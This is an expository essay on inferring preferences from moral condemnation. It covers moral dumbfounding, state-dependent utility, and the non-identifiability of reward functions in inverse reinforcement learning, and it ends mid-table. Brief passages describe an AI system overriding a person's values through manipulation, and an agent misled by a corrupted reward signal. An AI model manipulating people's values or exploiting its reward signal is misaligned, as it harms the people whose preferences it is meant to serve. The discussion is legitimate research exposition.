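# Separating beliefs from values when inferring preferences from moral condemnation

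## What a condemnation can mean

To condemn an act is to judge it morally wrong. Psychologists collect such judgments in interviews and surveys as evidence of what people care about, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) hope to build systems that learn human preferences from what people say and do, including their moral judgments. This evidence is hard to interpret because people may condemn an act in the same words for different reasons. One person may believe the act hurts someone, another may be following a rule learned in childhood, and a third may object to the act itself. Anyone who wants to infer preferences from condemnation therefore has to separate the condemner's beliefs from their values. Moral psychologists have approached this problem through experiments on taboo acts, and computer scientists through theorems about what can be inferred from behavior.

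### Julie and Mark

Much of the experimental work goes back to one short story. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, are traveling in France on summer vacation from college. One night, alone in a cabin near a beach, they decide it would be interesting and fun to have sex. Julie is already taking birth control pills, and Mark uses a condom as well. Both enjoy it. They decide not to do it again and keep the night a secret, which makes them feel closer to each other. Was it OK for them to make love?

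Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, wrote the story to be harmless because people in Western cultures commonly justify a condemnation by pointing to harm, and they wanted to remove that justification. Their participants also faced four other tasks. One was a story in which a woman cooks and eats a piece of a donated cadaver, and another was the Heinz dilemma, which asks whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The other two, which had no moral content, were drinking juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilized cockroach in it and signing away one's soul for two dollars on a paper marked as not a binding contract. After each answer the experimenter argued the other side, and the participants then rated their confusion, irritation and confidence, and how far they had relied on a gut feeling.

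Butterfill, in the lecture slides *Moral Dumbfounding*, stresses the Heinz dilemma because it gives a baseline: the psychologists expected it to prompt ordinary reasoning. People ran out of reasons more often when judging the siblings Julie and Mark. They made more bare declarations such as "It's just wrong to do that!" about the siblings than about Heinz, and more of them said outright that they could not explain their judgments.

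The share of participants who said that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20% at the start of the study to 32% by the end. Royzman, Kim and Leeman cite these figures in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) and count 31 participants, all undergraduates at the University of Virginia. McHugh's thesis, *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!"* (2018), puts the final sample at 30. With either count, the shift is about four people. The study was released as a 29-page report by Lund University's psychology department and never published in a peer-reviewed journal, which is a slim basis for a finding with so much influence on theories of moral judgment.

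The 2000 report defines moral dumbfounding as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". McHugh finds four elements in this definition (stubbornness, puzzlement, keeping the judgment, and lacking reasons) and regards only the last two as essential. That fits what Haidt recalled in an interview with Sommers (2005), that some participants looked flustered but others were what Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded".

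How common moral dumbfounding looks depends on what is counted. If 32% of participants ended up approving, 68% did not, but that 68% includes people who gave reasons as well as people who had none, and the report does not say how many were classed as dumbfounded. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) used computerized versions of the task and found rates of 20% in a college sample and 16% in an online one. Including unsupported declarations in the written answers raised the rates to 32% and 24%.

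### Explaining a "not OK"

Haidt took dumbfounding as evidence that moral judgments come from quick intuitions, with the reasoning added afterward. To learn what the participants value, we need to find out what their verdicts depend on, because a quick verdict can rest on a factual belief just as a slow one can. Three people, Nora, Tomas and Ruth, might hear the story and all answer "not OK".

Nora thinks that sex between siblings wrecks families. Her condemnation rests on a harm belief: a factual belief, true or false, that the act hurts or is likely to hurt someone. The word "likely" matters. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, compare the siblings to a drunk driver who gets home safely. People condemn the driver for the risk, and it is no answer to them that nobody got hurt this time. A harmlessness stipulation, meaning a statement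 in a test story that the act hurt nobody, rules out actual harm and leaves Nora free to object that Julie and Mark were lucky. (Many real participants may not have believed the stipulation in the first place.)

Tomas grew up hearing that brothers and sisters do not do that. He applies a learned rule, which is a prohibition that a person acquires from others or from experience and follows without working out the consequences each time. If an interviewer presses him for reasons, he will probably repeat the rule. Participants in a 1993 study by Haidt, Koller and Dias did much the same; one explained a verdict with "Because you're not supposed to cut up the flag". McHugh classifies such answers as unsupported declarations. Stanley and colleagues object that stating a principle does offer a reason, even if participants suspect that the experimenter wants something more. The objection seems right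 when the aim is to learn what Tomas values, because his answer may accurately describe where his verdict came from even though it is uninformative as a defense.

Ruth cares, for its own sake, that siblings do not become lovers. This is a terminal value, something a person cares about regardless of what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains a related idea, intrinsic value, as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Intrinsic value belongs to the thing, whereas a terminal value is a fact about the person, so Ruth can have hers whether or not any philosopher would endorse it. She too will run out of reasons under questioning, because a terminal value does not rest on further reasons, so an interviewer could easily record both her and Tomas as dumbfounded.

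A verdict can also be a passing emotional error. Paul says "not OK" in a moment of disgust and would take it back ten minutes later. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2008 experiment in which people judged hypothetical acts at either a clean desk or one with old food and sticky substances on it. Those most aware of changes in their own bodies tended to judge some of the acts more harshly at the dirty desk. This illustrates Paul's case but doesn't show how common such cases are.

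Royzman and colleagues interviewed a student who called the siblings' act "not OK", although she accepted that it did no harm and believed that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone gets hurt. When the interviewer had her review these answers together, she withdrew her condemnation, which may or may not have come from emotion. Another student also answered "not OK" but explained that he was only describing the prevailing norm, which he did not share, so his answer was not a condemnation.

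### What would change each speaker's mind

The explanations differ in what would make the speaker give up the verdict. Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the principle with someone who wants chocolate from the supermarket, and so also wants to drive there, get into the car and have the car keys. The person then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the store's chocolate. This one fact removes the reason for wanting the drive, the car and the keys, but the person still likes chocolate as much as before.

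Three hypothetical changes can help show what a condemnation means. In the first, the speaker comes to believe that the act neither hurt anyone nor risked hurting anyone. In the second, the source of the rule (parents, a church, a community) announces that the rule was a mistake. In the third, only the act remains, with no consequences, no rule and nobody to find out.

| Speaker | Accepts that the act was harmless and safe | Hears the rule's source withdraw it | Considers the act entirely by itself |
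|---|---|---|---|
| Nora (harm belief) | "Then it was OK." | "It still hurts people." | "I have nothing against it." |
| Tomas (learned rule) | "You still don't do that." | "Then perhaps it's all right." | "I can't say what would be wrong with it." |
| Ruth (terminal value) | "It's still wrong." | "It's still wrong." | "It's still wrong." |

These people think clearly and know their own minds. Real answers will be messier, and a verdict that does not change when the facts are corrected is especially easy to misread. Royzman and colleagues give the example of Cassie, who eats only dolphin-free tuna and turns down a can from her officemate Bernie. He explains that dolphins do not swim with this species, so the can is dolphin-free by default, but she still refuses. We could not call her unreasonable without knowing that she has no unstated rule against gifts from officemates and no doubts about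 Bernie's research. Similarly, someone who still condemns Julie and Mark after hearing that no harm occurred may be like Ruth or Tomas, or may be like Nora but not believe what she heard.

Considering the act by itself is an old philosophical device. G. E. Moore proposed a "test of isolation" in *Principia Ethica* (1903), which asks whether a thing has value apart from its relations to other things, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *Value, Philosophical theories of*. *Means and Ends* (Gloor, 2015) explains that people need such a device even to understand themselves, because they can mistake a means for an end if the two usually go together. To help people find out whether they value biodiversity for its own sake, Gloor has them imagine a rare rodent species that makes no difference to anything else. Incest is hard to isolate in this way because it is ordinarily associated with family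 damage, danger to children and a strong taboo. Hardly anyone has had occasion to consider the act without them, so Nora may sincerely describe herself as a Ruth.

One person can also condemn an act for several of these reasons. In earlier studies by Royzman and colleagues, participants who appealed to emotional harm regularly also appealed to the taboo ("Because you are not supposed to have sex with a relative") and to bad character ("impulsive", "irresponsible"). If someone shares both Nora's and Ruth's reasons, correcting the facts should soften the condemnation without removing it. One explanation can also support another. Tomas may follow his rule because he trusts that people are better off when everyone keeps it, even if he cannot say how. His support for the rule then rests on a belief about consequences, though he never uses that belief to judge a particular case.

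### What a wrong guess costs

In January 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults. McHugh, whose thesis opens with this episode, notes that the members did not discuss the petition's substance and gave no reason beyond a lack of public interest in pursuing it. A value learner is a person or AI system that tries to infer what people value from what they do and say. One asked to advise such a committee might have only that vote as evidence.

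If the members think like Nora but the value learner records their vote as a value, it will keep recommending the ban even after good evidence has removed the mistaken fear behind the vote. If they think like Ruth and the value learner attributes their vote to a mistaken fear, it will present evidence that the act is harmless, treat the objection as answered, and recommend something that still conflicts with their values.

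Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define the terms needed to state the problem exactly. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. Nora's policy, for example, includes answering "not OK" when someone asks her about Julie and Mark. A reward function formally represents what an agent wants by giving each action in each situation a number, between −1 and 1 in their setup. The planner is everything that turns the reward function into the policy, including the agent's beliefs, reasoning and errors. In symbols, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. Any pair of planner and reward function that produces the observed policy is a decomposition of it.

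Nora's reward function assigns low reward to harm, and her planner contains the belief that incest is harmful. Ruth's reward function assigns low reward to incest itself, so she can condemn it without believing that it does harm. Tomas's rule is harder to place because it might belong in the planner, as a shortcut to other things he wants, or in the reward function, if he has come to value keeping it for its own sake.

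This formalism also gives a common measure for both of the value learner's errors. The measure is regret, the gap between what the best possible policy would earn by a person's reward function and what the actual policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann count an AI system as overriding a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where the person's own policy leads to high regret. Their examples range from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. A system that talks Ruth out of her condemnation fits the definition, because she then acts in ways that score badly by what she really wants. A system that could correct Nora's false belief but doesn't also fits, because the definition has no neutral default and counts a failure to make a person fully rational as an override. By this measure, a value learner can't avoid overriding people just by leaving every condemnation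 unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which are the reasons many people would want the system not to interfere with Nora's beliefs.

A reward function is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data and the stated assumptions. Nora's answer, "not OK", does not make her reward function identifiable, since Ruth gives the same answer with a different one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without assumptions about the planner, even complete knowledge of a person's policy would not be enough to identify their reward function.

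## How a rational person's beliefs and values can trade places

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns people who may be irrational in unknown ways, but the problem remains even with someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a condemner's beliefs obey the laws of probability, she weighs every consequence by how likely she thinks it is, and she never makes a mistake in reasoning. Her verdict still depends on her beliefs and values together, and a change in one can exactly offset a change in the other.

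### Four ways to reach the same verdict

A small model makes this concrete. Let C be the strength of a person's condemnation, on a scale where 0 means no objection, and write

C = p·h + r + v

The first term multiplies p, the probability the person assigns to the act causing harm, by h, the weight she puts on that harm. The second term, r, is the pull of a learned rule, and v is how bad she considers the act in itself. The model is only an illustration. Nobody has measured condemnation in these units, and adding the terms assumes that they don't affect each other. That assumption is doubtful, because someone who fears the harm may also hold more strongly to the rule against the act.

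Suppose Nora, Tomas and Ruth each condemn Julie and Mark with a strength of 6, and so does a fourth person, Vera. Vera thinks harm is half as likely as Nora thinks it is, but she minds it twice as much.

| Speaker | p | h | r | v | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Vera | 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Tomas | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ruth | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If an interviewer asks Nora the same question a hundred times, she will answer 6 every time, and the interviewer will still have only one equation with four unknowns. The pairs of p and h that multiply to 6 form a curve, like the one economists have drawn for employers' beliefs and tastes in hiring, and her answer doesn't show where on that curve she is.

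Variation in p would help. Suppose a respondent starts with p = 0.6 and C = 6, learns something reassuring, and ends with p = 0.2 and C = 4. Her condemnation fell by 2 while her probability fell by 0.4, so h is 2/0.4 = 5. Harm accounted for 3 of the original 6, and r and v together account for the other 3. Changes in p cannot show how that 3 divides between a rule and a terminal value. The calculation assumes that h, r and v stayed constant while p changed, and it requires actual values of p. If the interviewer knows only that some news halved p for both Nora and Vera, she sees both drop from 6 to 3 and still cannot separate their beliefs from their values.

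### The rescaling argument

The trade between Nora and Vera is a case of a general result in decision theory. Decision theorists describe uncertainty with a list of states, the different ways the world might be. A person gives each state s a probability p(s), and gives each option a in that state a utility u(a,s), a number for how good the option would be if the state were the true one. On the standard account, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility:

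Σ p(s)·u(a,s)

Now take any other probabilities q(s) that give some weight to exactly the same states, and multiply every utility in state s by p(s)/q(s). The expected utility becomes

Σ q(s)·[p(s)/q(s)]·u(a,s) = Σ p(s)·u(a,s)

The q(s) cancels, so every option keeps the same expected utility. A person with the new beliefs and utilities would choose exactly as the first person does from any set of options, so we could never distinguish the two by observing more choices of the same kind.

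In a numerical example, Nora and Vera sit on a committee that must decide whether to legalize incest between consenting adults. Both give the ban a utility of 0 and see some good in leaving people free if the practice turns out to be harmless.

| Member | Probability of harm | Utility of legalizing if harmful | Utility of legalizing if harmless | Expected utility of legalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
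| Nora | 0.6 | −10 | 4 | −4.4 |
| Vera | 0.3 | −20 | 2.29 | −4.4 |

Vera's utilities are Nora's multiplied by 0.6/0.3 in the harmful state and by 0.4/0.7 in the harmless one. Both vote for the ban, and they would also agree on every compromise bill.

Showing Nora and Vera the same evidence may not reveal how their beliefs and values differ. Suppose both read a study whose result is six times as likely if the practice is harmless as if it is harmful. By Bayes' rule, Nora's probability of harm falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and Vera's falls from 0.3 to about 0.07. Legalizing now has a positive expected utility for both, so both switch their votes. But if the chair asks them to suppose that the probability of harm is 0.2, Nora would legalize (her expected utility is 1.2) and Vera would not (hers is about −2.2). To separate their beliefs from their values, we need to know the probability each assigns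 to harm, which we can't work out from the strength of the evidence alone.

But rescaling multiplies utilities by positive numbers, so it cannot turn an option that a person likes in some state into one she dislikes there. Nora favors legalizing in the harmless state and Ruth opposes it even there, so rescaling cannot turn Nora's utilities into Ruth's. Each gives a single verdict, and the two verdicts match, but choices specifically about harmless cases would tell them apart, as long as both think such cases possible. If Nora is certain that incest always does damage, the harmless state doesn't affect any of her choices, so we can't learn from them what she would want in it.

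### Savage's solution and its convention

Many economists and statisticians nevertheless speak of inferring a person's probabilities from her choices. They justify this with a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. The idea is that if someone prefers a ticket that pays $100 if it rains to one that pays $100 if it snows, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage listed postulates that a rational person's preferences should satisfy, and proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as if she maximizes expected utility with a unique probability for each event.

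The uniqueness depends on treating utility as state-independent, which means that a prize is worth the same to the person whichever state is true. Savage's postulates include two related conditions. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) explains that one requires a preference between two prizes to hold in every event the person regards as possible, and the other requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she prefers to bet on. A person who meets both conditions can always be represented as having state-independent utility, but this doesn't show that she has it, because the rescaled versions fit her choices equally well.

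*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) shows how far off the standard reading can be. A woman's husband is paralyzed and may or may not recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money is worth the same to her either way, her indifference means that she gives recovery a probability of 90%. But she values money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. In Tsakas's example, she actually gives recovery a probability of 10%, so her indifference implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. That ratio is extreme, but it is consistent with her choices.

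The mathematician Robert Aumann described a case of a sick spouse in a letter to Savage, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Savage granted that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". He also suggested treating "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded" as different prizes. Baccelli objects that this forces the person to rank impossible options, such as one that delivers $50 and a successful operation even in the state where the operation fails.

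Edi Karni, an economist who has long criticized state-independence, calls it a convention. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008), he writes that it "lacks choice-theoretic meaning" because the postulates do not imply it, so no pattern of choices could refute it. According to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), an early view among theorists was that the convention does no harm, because every rescaled version predicts the same choices. That is enough for an insurer who only wants to know which policies will sell, but a value learner needs to know what Nora actually believes.

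### Does the convention suit moral verdicts?

Applying state-independence directly to the verdict would absurdly imply that Nora considers the siblings' act equally bad whether or not anyone gets hurt. That sets h to zero, which turns her into Ruth by assumption. Frank Ramsey, who proposed measuring belief through bets before Savage did, started from an "ethically neutral" event, which Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, describes as one where the person does not care whether it happens. Harm to a family is clearly not such an event.

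The convention is more promising when applied to something else whose value might stay constant, such as money. Julie and Mark are fictional, so no fact could settle a bet about them, but Nora could bet on whether a forthcoming study will find that such relationships break up families. The method then requires her money, but not her moral verdict, to have the same value in both states.

Even that can fail. Nora might feel that winnings from a family's ruin are tainted and worth only half as much to her. Her bets would then imply a probability of about 0.43 when she believes 0.6, and a value learner who knows that C is 6 would estimate her h as 14 instead of 10. If she relished being proved right, so that the winnings were worth double, her bets would imply a probability of 0.75 and an h of 8. Without knowing which feeling she has, we can't tell whether the estimate of h is too high or too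 low.

Baccelli's first paper includes a case similar to that of a fierce condemner. A political expert believes a candidate will win but thinks the victory would be such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her afterward. She won't bet on the outcome she expects, so someone who relies on her bets will conclude that she expects the opposite. Tsakas's earlier paper lists legal judgments among the settings where utility depends on the state, and adds that psychologists' explanations of political polarization, such as motivated reasoning and favoritism toward one's own group, assume the same dependence. Moral condemnation seems to be another such setting. State-independence may be close enough to the truth when someone who is not much upset makes a small bet about strangers. It is least credible for the people who condemn most strongly, who are often the ones whose beliefs we most want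 to know.

Bets that violate Savage's conditions show an experimenter that a person's utility depends on the state, but bets that satisfy them do not rule this out. Baccelli considers four ways a Mr. Smith might respond if his wife died after a risky operation. If he would become more cautious with money, or come to dislike having it, his bets violate one of the conditions. If he would be downhearted and enjoy money half as much, his bets satisfy all of them, but the standard method gives her survival a probability of two-thirds even though he thinks survival and death equally likely. If he would be so devastated that money meant nothing to him, his bets again satisfy the conditions, and the method gives her death a probability of zero.

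### What the critics propose instead

The simplest alternative is to ask people what they believe. Psychologists studying condemnation do this routinely, but economists have resisted it because they want to identify the beliefs that people act on. Most of the critics' proposals still use only preferences, but have people compare a wider range of things.

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, have people rank options under stated probabilities. Their example is a football fan who can watch a game in an open stadium or on television. Before hearing the forecast, he can say which he would prefer if the chance of rain were 15%, and perhaps that he would go only if it were below 10%. Because he is given the probability, his answers reflect only his utilities. Another axiom requires these hypothetical preferences to agree with his actual ones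 within each state. Comparing the two sets of preferences then yields his actual probabilities, provided that he prefers some prizes to others in every state.

The proviso deals with an ambiguity that Savage's framework cannot express. A person who doesn't care what she would get in some state may think the state impossible, or may think it possible but be indifferent between its outcomes. Hypothetical preferences distinguish the two, since someone who merely thinks the state impossible will still have preferences when asked to suppose it. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, also derived beliefs from preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution, but Karni and the philosopher Philippe Mongin later showed in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* that the derived beliefs depend on which hypothetical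 distribution the theorist picks. Karni and Schmeidler's version does give a unique answer.

The drawback is that some of the comparisons correspond to no choice that anyone could make. The fan must rank sitting in the stadium in the rain against sitting at home in sunshine, and Karni and Schmeidler admit that a real situation of this kind is hard to imagine. This should be a minor drawback for moral psychologists, who already work with hypothetical cases. Telling respondents that an act is harmless in effect elicits a hypothetical preference with the probability of harm set to zero. The response isolates r + v only if the respondent really adopts that probability.

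The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze looked instead to cases where people can affect which state comes about. Someone who works to make a state more likely reveals that she prefers it, whereas someone who only bets on it does not. In *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, Drèze and Rustichini hold that where people have no such influence, their observable choices do not identify their probabilities. Baccelli later disputes this for people who depart from expected utility in certain ways, but he agrees that choices alone cannot identify the probabilities of someone who maximizes expected utility in the ordinary way and cannot influence events. An ideally rational reader of the Julie and Mark story fits that description rather well, because she is judging something that is already over.

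Tsakas solves this by asking about a proxy, a second uncertain matter in which the person has no stake once the first is settled. Suppose the paralyzed man enters a drug trial and has a 50% chance of getting the drug instead of a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he got, so her bets on that question are free of the usual distortion. She thinks there is an 80% chance he had the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. Those answers average to the known 50% only if she gives recovery an overall probability of 25%, since 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. The joint probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 20%, or 5%. Dividing by the 50% chance of a placebo gives 10%, the probability she assigned to his recovery before she heard about the drug.

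Tsakas also describes a proxy that would be easier to adapt to moral cases. In the example, a doctor who is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan has predicted that a patient will recover. Similarly, Nora could be told that a report found no harm to a certain family, and that its writer was either a trained clinician or a fraud. She would then give two probabilities that the writer was a clinician, one supposing the family was in fact harmed and one supposing it was not. This replaces the assumption that Nora doesn't care about harm with the assumption that, once she knows whether the family was harmed, she doesn't care who wrote the report. The second assumption is much easier to believe, though we cannot verify it from choices either.

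Researchers who train AI systems on human choices also risk confusing beliefs with values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning that infer preferences by assuming that people maximize expected reward given their beliefs. One shared difficulty it lists is that several reward functions can explain the same behavior. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example with a false belief. A person compares two short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. She prefers the clip where it moves left because she thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure. In fact, the left side is a dead end. A system that knows this and assumes she does too will conclude that she wants the robot on the left for its own sake.

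Their remedy is to score each clip by the rewards within it plus the person's own estimate of the rewards that will follow, and to learn both the rewards and the estimate from her choices. Her mistake about the grid then affects the estimate but not the inferred rewards. They prove that this method recovers her goals if, among other conditions, all her choices reflect one consistent set of beliefs about what happens after a clip ends. The method can separate beliefs from rewards because the clip specifies what has happened so far, so her beliefs matter only for what comes next. Like the clips, stories in moral psychology stop early. Julie and Mark feel closer when their story ends, but Nora may be condemning what she expects to happen to them over the next ten years.

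## Why more observation and a preference for simplicity do not settle it

Collecting more of Nora's verdicts does not settle which beliefs and values produced them. Inverse reinforcement learning, a field of machine learning, studies this kind of inference, using programs to find a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behavior. Longer and more varied records help when the agent is rational and its beliefs are known, but neither condition holds for most people who condemn something. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to a perfect record, and they argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help either.

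### What varied environments can do

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a small example of the ordinary ambiguity. An agent that moves from location A to location B may like B, or it may dislike A.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If we double all of an agent's rewards, it still ranks its options in the same order. Reward shaping causes more trouble, because it can move reward from an outcome to the action that leads there. Let h be any function that gives each situation a number, let β be the discount factor (how much a reward counts if it comes one step later), and let p(s'|s,a) be the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s'. Rawat and Rust write the reshaped rewards as

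r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a)·h(s') − h(s)

Every choice of h leaves the agent's best policy unchanged.

With the right h, this formula turns Nora's rewards into Ruth's. Suppose Nora can keep the ban on incest or lift it. Lifting it brings an immediate benefit of 3, but she believes it also brings a 0.6 chance of harm to a family, which she counts as −10. If we ignore discounting (β = 1) and set h to −10 for the situation in which a family has come to harm and to 0 everywhere else, the formula raises the reward for the harm from −10 to 0 and lowers the reward for lifting the ban by 6.

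| Reward function | Reward for lifting the ban | Reward when a family comes to harm | Total for lifting if harm has probability 0.6 | Total for lifting if harm has probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's | 3 | −10 | −3 | 1 |
| Reshaped | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Someone with the reshaped rewards objects to lifting the ban and doesn't mind the harm. While the chance of harm stays at 0.6, she and Nora both vote to keep the ban. If the chance falls to 0.2, Nora votes to lift it and the other person still votes to keep it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general theorem that behavior in one environment identifies rewards only up to this kind of reshaping, however much data we collect.

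So it helps to change the environment. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that two environments are enough to identify an agent's rewards up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between them. The choice of environments also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds that have the same features in different layouts. Feedback from one layout leaves strictly more candidate reward functions than feedback from the other, and a reward function learned only in the less informative layout can fail when the agent moves to another. Similarly, a psychologist could write a hundred stories in which incest damages a family and never learn whether a respondent is like Nora or like Ruth.

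These methods have worked at a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Most such methods assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. That is plausible for someone choosing between familiar roads, but much less so for taboo acts, which few people have observed. The assumption also rules out the false harm beliefs we want to detect. Suppose Nora moves to a society where the real chance of harm is 0.2 but goes on believing it is 0.6. She will still vote for the ban, and a researcher who assumes rational expectations will conclude that she has Ruth's values.

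Inferring beliefs and values together leaves too many unknowns. For a problem with S situations and A actions, Rawat and Rust count 1 + S(A − 1) + S²A unknowns in the discount factor, rewards and beliefs, while the policy provides only S(A − 1) numbers. With three situations and two actions, that makes 22 unknowns and 3 numbers, so researchers have to fill the gap with assumptions. Anderson and colleagues could infer what professional tennis players believe about their serves because players presumably want to win, but we have no equally safe guess about what a condemner wants.

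If the beliefs are known but the rewards are not, economists often assume that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every situation. When that assumption is wrong, the model can fit the behavior perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. Rawat and Rust illustrate this with an estimator that sets each action's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Someone who condemns an act 90% of the time would get a reward of −0.11 for condemning and −2.30 for approving. Those rewards reproduce her behavior exactly, but we learn from them only that she usually condemns the act.

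Weaker assumptions about rationality also let us infer less about preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning to act well. If all we assume is that their average regret shrinks toward zero, we can recover only the action they prefer in each situation. If we assume that they are noisily rational, meaning that they make large mistakes less often than small ones, we can also use their mistakes to infer how they rank the other options and estimate their rewards. But a noisily rational person has to know how good every option is, which real people do not. Rawat and Rust note that researchers have done relatively little to infer the rewards of people with limited rationality, or to find out whether a poor choice comes from a false belief or from a failure to optimize.

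### Any reward function fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, and so can already predict everything the person will do. The only task left is to decompose the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R.

Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into π. A planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives is enough to prove this. A reward function that assigns high reward to broken families is therefore compatible with everything Nora has said or done, if we pair it with a planner that produces her behavior regardless. The theorem also states that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function leads the planner to produce that policy, which is true by definition.

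Using probabilities does not avoid the problem. To learn about R from a policy, a value learner needs to know how likely a person with that reward function is to behave this way:

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p)·P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is the prior probability of each. Suppose the only candidates are Nora's reward function and Ruth's, and the value learner initially considers them equally likely. People with Ruth's reward function always condemn the siblings, while people with Nora's do so only if they believe incest is harmful. If 70% of people with Nora's reward function believe this, someone who condemns the siblings has a 41% chance of having Nora's reward function. If only 10% believe it, the chance is 9%. The verdict is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from P(p), which the value learner can't infer from verdicts. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this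 to Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann draw on Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) for how badly a value learner could do if it acts without knowing the reward function. That paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studies agents that see a distorted version of the true reward. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor shorts out in the shower and shows the highest possible reading. If any distortion is possible, the robot can't rule out that the shower reading is correct and its reward for baking cakes is false.

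The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. If the true reward in a situation is R in the first world, it is 1 − R in the mirror world, and the distortion there changes so that both worlds look the same to the agent. Over t steps, the agent's true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to t. Let G be the agent's total in the first world, and let M and m be the highest and lowest totals possible there. The agent's regret in the first world is M − G. In the mirror world, the highest possible total is t − m and the agent gets t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. M − m is also the largest regret any policy could have in the first world, so if we choose the world where it is greatest, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the worst possible regret.

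Suppose a value learner makes ten recommendations to keep or lift a ban, and each correct one earns 1. Keeping the ban is always correct in one world, and lifting it is always correct in the other. If the learner recommends keeping the ban k times, its regret is 10 − k in the first world and k in the second. Recommending each option five times minimizes its worst-case regret, which is then 5 out of a possible 10.

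Armstrong and Mindermann's observer is in the same position, with the planner as the distortion. NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted their paper, published its reviewers' comments on an earlier draft. One reviewer thought this part added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues, and advised the authors to emphasize their results about simplicity. The criticism and advice seem fair, because few people would expect to learn much about someone's values if they were willing to consider any planner, and scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones.

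### Three simple accounts of one judge

A preference for simplicity can work well when the planner is known. Shehab and colleagues assume that an agent is noisily rational and that its rewards may change over time. Infinitely many sequences of rewards would explain its behavior, so they choose one with the fewest changes and prove that their algorithm finds it efficiently. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether simplicity could identify the planner and the reward function together.

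They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because any program that prints them would be little shorter than a list of the results. Occam's razor then means preferring the pair of planner and reward function with the shortest program.

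Suppose a judge, Iris, condemns the siblings' sex, eating a piece of a donated cadaver and cutting up a flag. A reasonable account might be that she thinks incest is harmful, objects to cannibalism for its own sake and learned a rule about flags. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs, accounts that fit the behavior without explaining it.

| Account of Iris | Reward for condemning | Reward for approving | Planner |
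|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 0 | 0 | Condemns whatever the rewards are |
| Condemning for its own sake | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Reversed | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

On the reflex account, Iris has no values, and her condemnation is automatic, like a knee jerk. In symbols, this account is (p_π, 0), where p_π is the planner from the proof of Theorem 1, which ignores its input.

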